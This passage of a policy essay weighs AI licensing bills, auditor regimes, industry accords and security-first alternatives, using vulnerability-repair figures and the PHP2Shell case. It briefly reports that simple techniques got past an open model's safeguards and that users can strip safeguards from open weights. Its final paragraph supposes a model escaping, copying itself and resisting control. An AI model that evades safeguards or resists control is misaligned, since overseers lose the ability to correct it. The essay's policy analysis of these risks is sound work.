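None of these laws would make Larkfield wait for approval before it launched Heron. Ziosi and colleagues see California's law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, because it lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose the results. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Published plans would also give standard-writers real methods to compare. But if each company tests for different things in different ways, the plans may never lead to a common measurement.

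The FRONTIER Act would license auditors instead of models, with the aim of moving from disclosure to measurement. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own plan. Neither could have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the findings. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. This organisation would judge whether the plan was good enough, cover internal use as well as public release, and report at least every six months.

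An organisation that wanted a licence would propose its own tests and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. The organisation would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Competing organisations might find better methods than a single committee would. But Larkfield would choose which one to hire, and it might prefer the one whose tests Heron was most likely to do well on. Licensed organisations would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one of the usual reasons for auditors to be careful.

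The bill gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no date for granting the first licence. Very large developers would not have to hire a licensed organisation until a year after the first licence was granted. The six-monthly reports might therefore not begin for two years, and would never begin if no organisation qualified. Officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, but not lower it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were already below that threshold.

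The emergency power in the bill would have changed the dispute of June 2026. The Commerce Secretary could still have stopped a model at once by declaring an imminent catastrophic risk, but this provisional order would have lapsed after 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one and gave written reasons. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and got a decision within 30 days, with the burden of proof on the government. No federal official, including the president, could lawfully have used any other power to restrict a model on those grounds. However, courts could not normally have reviewed the provisional order, so the Secretary could still have kept a model off the market for some weeks on weak evidence.

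The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which could displace much of the three state laws. An earlier draft limited this ban to three years, but the July text gives no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate to set a minimum that states could exceed. A single federal rule is simpler to follow, but it gives officials fewer approaches to compare when developing standards.

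### Auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page text. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive the findings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord suggests that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

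The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle what the auditors should check. The January standards may not help much. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls", so each company could apparently write its own. If Larkfield's standard required only that engineers review the monitoring logs once a month, an auditor could confirm that they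 did and find nothing wrong.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. An auditing firm might assess controls it helped to design. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from formal requirements for assessors.

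Still, hiring auditors early could help produce a standard. Six auditors working in six companies will learn which records exist, which controls they can test and where the companies' methods differ. If the auditors published their own methods, NIST could compare them. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, has the auditors report only to a board committee, so most of that knowledge may stay inside the companies.

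### Would standards arrive without a deadline?

Supporters of licensing reply that putting standards first can easily lead to having neither standards nor licences. A company that dislikes licensing has little reason to help finish a standard that would bring licensing closer. It can always ask for one more study, often for a good scientific reason.

Europe provides some evidence that deadlines make standards bodies work faster. In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026. They had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, with comments from the enquiry left for the next version. The boards would probably not have done this without an approaching legal deadline. But outsiders had less chance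 to change the text as a result, and most of the standards were still unfinished a year later.

Drug regulation is a more encouraging precedent, because the 1962 law came before the FDA's two-trial standard for proving that a drug works. But researchers already knew how to run a controlled trial by then. Nobody has an equally trusted method for showing that an AI model will not cause a rare catastrophe.

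Companies can also capture a standard, perhaps more easily than a statute, because fewer people watch the drafting. Large Chinese technology companies helped write the standard that China's regulators use to judge chatbots. In Europe, the European Ombudsman received a complaint about the range of experts on the AI committee and the transparency rules that CEN and CENELEC follow. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in late November. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding of AI evaluators to banks paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They want only neutral funders to pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies to pay for shared testing equipment.

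Another weakness of voluntary standards is that the company most likely to cause trouble is also the most likely to ignore them. The groups behind the letter to the Senate therefore want binding standards. These would be a form of regulation, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a failed test should block a release.

Waiting for standards before licensing also does not remove officials' discretion. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, when there was neither a licensing law nor an agreed standard.

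### Testing first, then requiring a pass

Several proposals avoid choosing between standards and licences by making tests compulsory, or at least routine, before setting a pass mark. Salvador's *Certified Safe* would improve evaluations first. Its regulator would later agree a list of requirements with each developer, and these lists could serve as drafts for a general standard. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would start with compulsory tests and leave certification for later.

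Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another version on 14 July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to a new standards body, which would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Hassabis modelled the body on FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms and is funded by them and supervised by a government agency. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of release in the United States once the process was shown to work. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

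Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think such a body could work but list problems that Congress or the administration would have to solve. The body would have early access to every leading model, making it a prime target for spies. Allied governments might not trust standards from an American body funded by AI companies. Developers currently decide what outside evaluators may see, so the body would need a guaranteed right of access. They do not see these problems as a reason to delay.

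The weak point in a two-stage plan is the move from voluntary to mandatory. If that move happens only "once the process has proved itself", it could come next year or never, and the companies would have an interest in disputing the proof. Congress could define the required proof beforehand. For example, two laboratories might each test 20 models, ten of which researchers had deliberately given a dangerous ability. The test would be ready for use in licensing if both laboratories caught at least nine of those ten and wrongly flagged at most one of the other ten.

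Even that would be fairly weak evidence. A laboratory that caught nine out of ten dangerous test models could still be missing almost 40% of such models in general, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it caught 90 out of 100, that figure would fall to about 16%, but building 100 of them would cost more and create its own risks.

A law of this kind would also need a fallback in case the test was not ready by a set date. Companies would gain from delay if the system stayed voluntary by default, while a default ban on new models would deprive the public of useful products because scientists had failed to solve a hard problem. A reasonable middle course would be to let the regulator impose an interim test for one or two specific dangers, with an expiry date, while work on the full standard continued.

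## Would security research protect people better than a release gate?

Even an interim test would take money and skilled people, and some critics of licensing think both would do more good in security work. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments should prepare for a world where anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and would work on securing government and private computer systems instead.

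The security-first argument covers three kinds of work. Engineers can find and fix the software flaws that attackers would exploit, AI companies can protect their models' trained parameters (weights) from theft, and researchers can improve the safeguards against model misuse.

### How a gate could hurt defenders

A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. If a regulator held Heron for four months, hospital engineers would have to wait for it, and attackers might get an open-weight model with similar abilities not long after that. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found that its hacking ability matched that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For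 most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The institute did not know whether open models would also match Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close within about five months. It built working attack code in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

Critics also say that restricting a model hides its flaws. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that decades of work in information security favour dealing with risks openly over "security through obscurity". The June 2026 episode partly supports this, since within days of Fable's launch Amazon's researchers found a gap in its safeguards that thousands of hours of earlier testing had missed. But Anthropic could close that gap because Fable ran on Anthropic's computers.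 Nobody can update every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so the argument supports letting many outsiders test a model more strongly than it supports publishing the model's parameters.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The security firm VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that public records listed 93,450 software flaws for 2026 by early November. VulnCheck traced 442 of them to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two of those. That is reassuring, but maintainers usually heard about these flaws before the public did, so attackers might do more damage with flaws they found first.

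Anthropic keeps the best public record of how repairs are going. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early use of Mythos to search important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and lists what it finds in a public ledger. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as of 2 November and counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, the people who look after each project (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

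Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's own dashboard, which includes fixes that maintainers published without replying to the flaw report. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement.

Even on the more favorable count, fixes lag far behind reports. Maintainers published those 629 fixes in about seven months, or three a day, and at that rate the other 4,458 would take four years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had counted only 2,096 reports to maintainers in early September.

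Much of the delay comes from checking whether a finding is real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws. Projects can now choose to receive reports that nobody has checked, which moves the checking to their maintainers. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

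Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search in which every finding is checked before it is reported. It has reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in his own method, and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,000, but the figures suggest that extra money should fund checking and repair before more searching.

Slow repair matters more if other people are finding the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites such rediscovery as a reason to give maintainers less time. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw.

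### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, says it found a critical flaw in 2024 but the fix stalled. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded security team. It also got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that a security firm began an audit under that programme and soon asked for an urgent meeting about two critical flaws. Either flaw could let a stranger run programs on a web server.

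The people who knew about the PHP2Shell flaws had agreed to stay silent until Thursday 22 October. The news leaked that Tuesday, and PHP's developers released the fix a day early (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). Someone had already tried to use one of the flaws on 17 October, and mass attempts began soon after the fix came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Website operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*).

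Mass attacks did not follow, at least in the first days, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, which covers the situation in late October. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the fast response may be one reason little happened.

This is a good case for the security-first side. A funded team and an audit repaired a flaw that PHP's developers had known about since 2024, which a release gate for AI models would not have done. The work led to further repairs. In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) turned what the two flaws had in common into an automatic check. The check exposed another critical flaw, which PHP's developers fixed on 19 November.

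But a published fix protects only the servers that install it, and Arghire notes that many run outdated versions of PHP. If a company had given everyone a much better tool for finding such flaws that week, attackers could have used it at once, while many operators were still looking for the fix.

### The same figures as a case for delay

If vulnerabilities take longer to fix than to find, supporters of a release gate can argue, sometimes rightly, that defenders need time more than they need another model on sale.

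Suppose Heron can find 9,000 serious flaws in hospital software, and an open-weight model will be able to find the same ones 150 days after Heron is ready. The table measures the danger in flaw-days. A flaw adds one flaw-day for each day that attackers can find it and nobody has fixed it.

| Policy | 50 repairs a day | 10 repairs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets Heron at once | 810,000 | 4.05 million |
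| Everyone waits 120 days, then gets it at once | 810,000, starting later | 4.05 million, starting later |
| Defenders get it 150 days before anyone else | 22,500 | 2.8 million |

In the first row, engineers repair 50 flaws a day, so the number of open flaws falls steadily from 9,000 to zero over 180 days, which gives 9,000 × 180 / 2 = 810,000 flaw-days. In the last row, they have repaired 7,500 flaws before attackers can start and fix the other 1,500 over the next 30 days, which gives 1,500 × 30 / 2 = 22,500 flaw-days.

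The critics are right that a gate only postpones the danger if it also shuts out defenders. Giving defenders a head start reduces the danger by a factor of 36 if repairs are quick, but by only about 30% if they are slow. The two policies therefore work best together, and a government that delayed public release without paying for repairs would waste most of the delay.

The example is too simple. Attackers would not find all 9,000 flaws on their first day, and some flaws matter far more than others. Defenders could also use Heron to write fixes, so a stronger model might speed up repair as well as discovery.

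### What early access has achieved

Early access for defenders combines the two approaches, because the developer withholds a model from the public while vetted organisations use it to find and repair flaws. Critics of licensing can accept this. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls it reasonable for defenders to get powerful new tools early. They may still disagree with supporters of licensing about who chooses the defenders and whether anyone can make a developer wait.

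Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had access in early April and had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Anthropic then let more organisations join. In October it merged the project with its scheme for verifying security professionals, creating three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

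Outsiders can't tell how many of those 10,000 flaws the partners fixed. Cornelißen notes that the public ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The low repair figures for open-source software may therefore understate what the project achieved, perhaps by a lot.

The head start on Mythos Preview lasted about five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters. Z.ai had held the parameters back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A voluntary delay by a Chinese developer is encouraging, but two weeks is less than half the time Anthropic will allow maintainers to address a single serious flaw.

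By 6 October, more than a month after that release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does a little, but victims often can't tell what tools an attacker used, and the lack of linked attacks could also be because Glasswing's partners had fixed the worst flaws by then.

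Rejecting a gate would not by itself fund this work. Since July, the Treasury has run a clearinghouse for coordinating fixes, under the June 2026 executive order. Yet the Trump administration has cut the staff of CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, by a third, and its latest budget would cut another $700 million from the agency, according to the Brennan Center. Congress could also fund both a gate and security research, for example by charging licence applicants a fee that pays maintainers.

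### Protecting parameters from theft

A thief who copied Heron's parameters on the tenth day of a 150-day head start would destroy most of the head start's value. A gate also gives thieves more reason to try, because the developer spends longer holding a model that is better than anything on sale.

There is little public evidence about how well companies protect their models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. The number of fixes does not show how many weaknesses remain, or whether a foreign intelligence service could still get in.

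The two sides disagree least about security, since *Certified Safe* and the weapons-style framework both include security requirements. They still differ on whether companies should be compelled to meet them. The case for compulsion is fairly strong, because a company whose model is stolen bears only part of the resulting damage. But even perfect protection would delay the use of stolen models for hacking by only the few months until open-weight models caught up.

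### Safeguards against misuse

Research on safeguards has made a visible difference to models that run on their developers' computers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic and were testing a competitor's model, but the gap is large.

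These gains mostly disappear once a developer publishes a model's parameters. AISI explains that users can then remove the safeguards and the developer can no longer monitor or ban them. Better safeguards therefore complement limits on open release more than they replace them.

They also have trouble telling criminals from professionals. Uren describes a young and rather careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from older Claude and GPT models. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren says this is because legitimate security testing and criminal hacking look the same unless one knows the user's intent. Developers have responded partly by vetting the users who get the most capable versions. Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a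 system meant to detect misuse automatically without retaining business customers' data.

### Why the argument weakens beyond hacking

The security-first approach suits software unusually well. The ability to find a flaw also helps in fixing it, engineers can test the fix on a copy of the software, and once a hospital installs the fix, that flaw is closed in its systems.

Biological defence has no equivalent of a software update. A model might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. A five-month head start would therefore achieve much less, and one failure could kill a great many people. So the case for keeping a dangerous ability away from the public is stronger for pathogens than for hacking. A restriction might also last longer, because open-weight models may be further behind in biology than in hacking. AISI cautions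 that its results on hacking cannot be extended to other abilities.

If people lose control of a model, it may happen inside the company before anyone considers a release. Fixing outside software would help somewhat, since an escaped model would have fewer weak systems to break into, and protecting the parameters well might stop it from copying itself elsewhere. But neither measure would make the model less likely to resist control. Reducing that risk depends more on research into why models act against instructions, and on checks before a company's own staff use a model.
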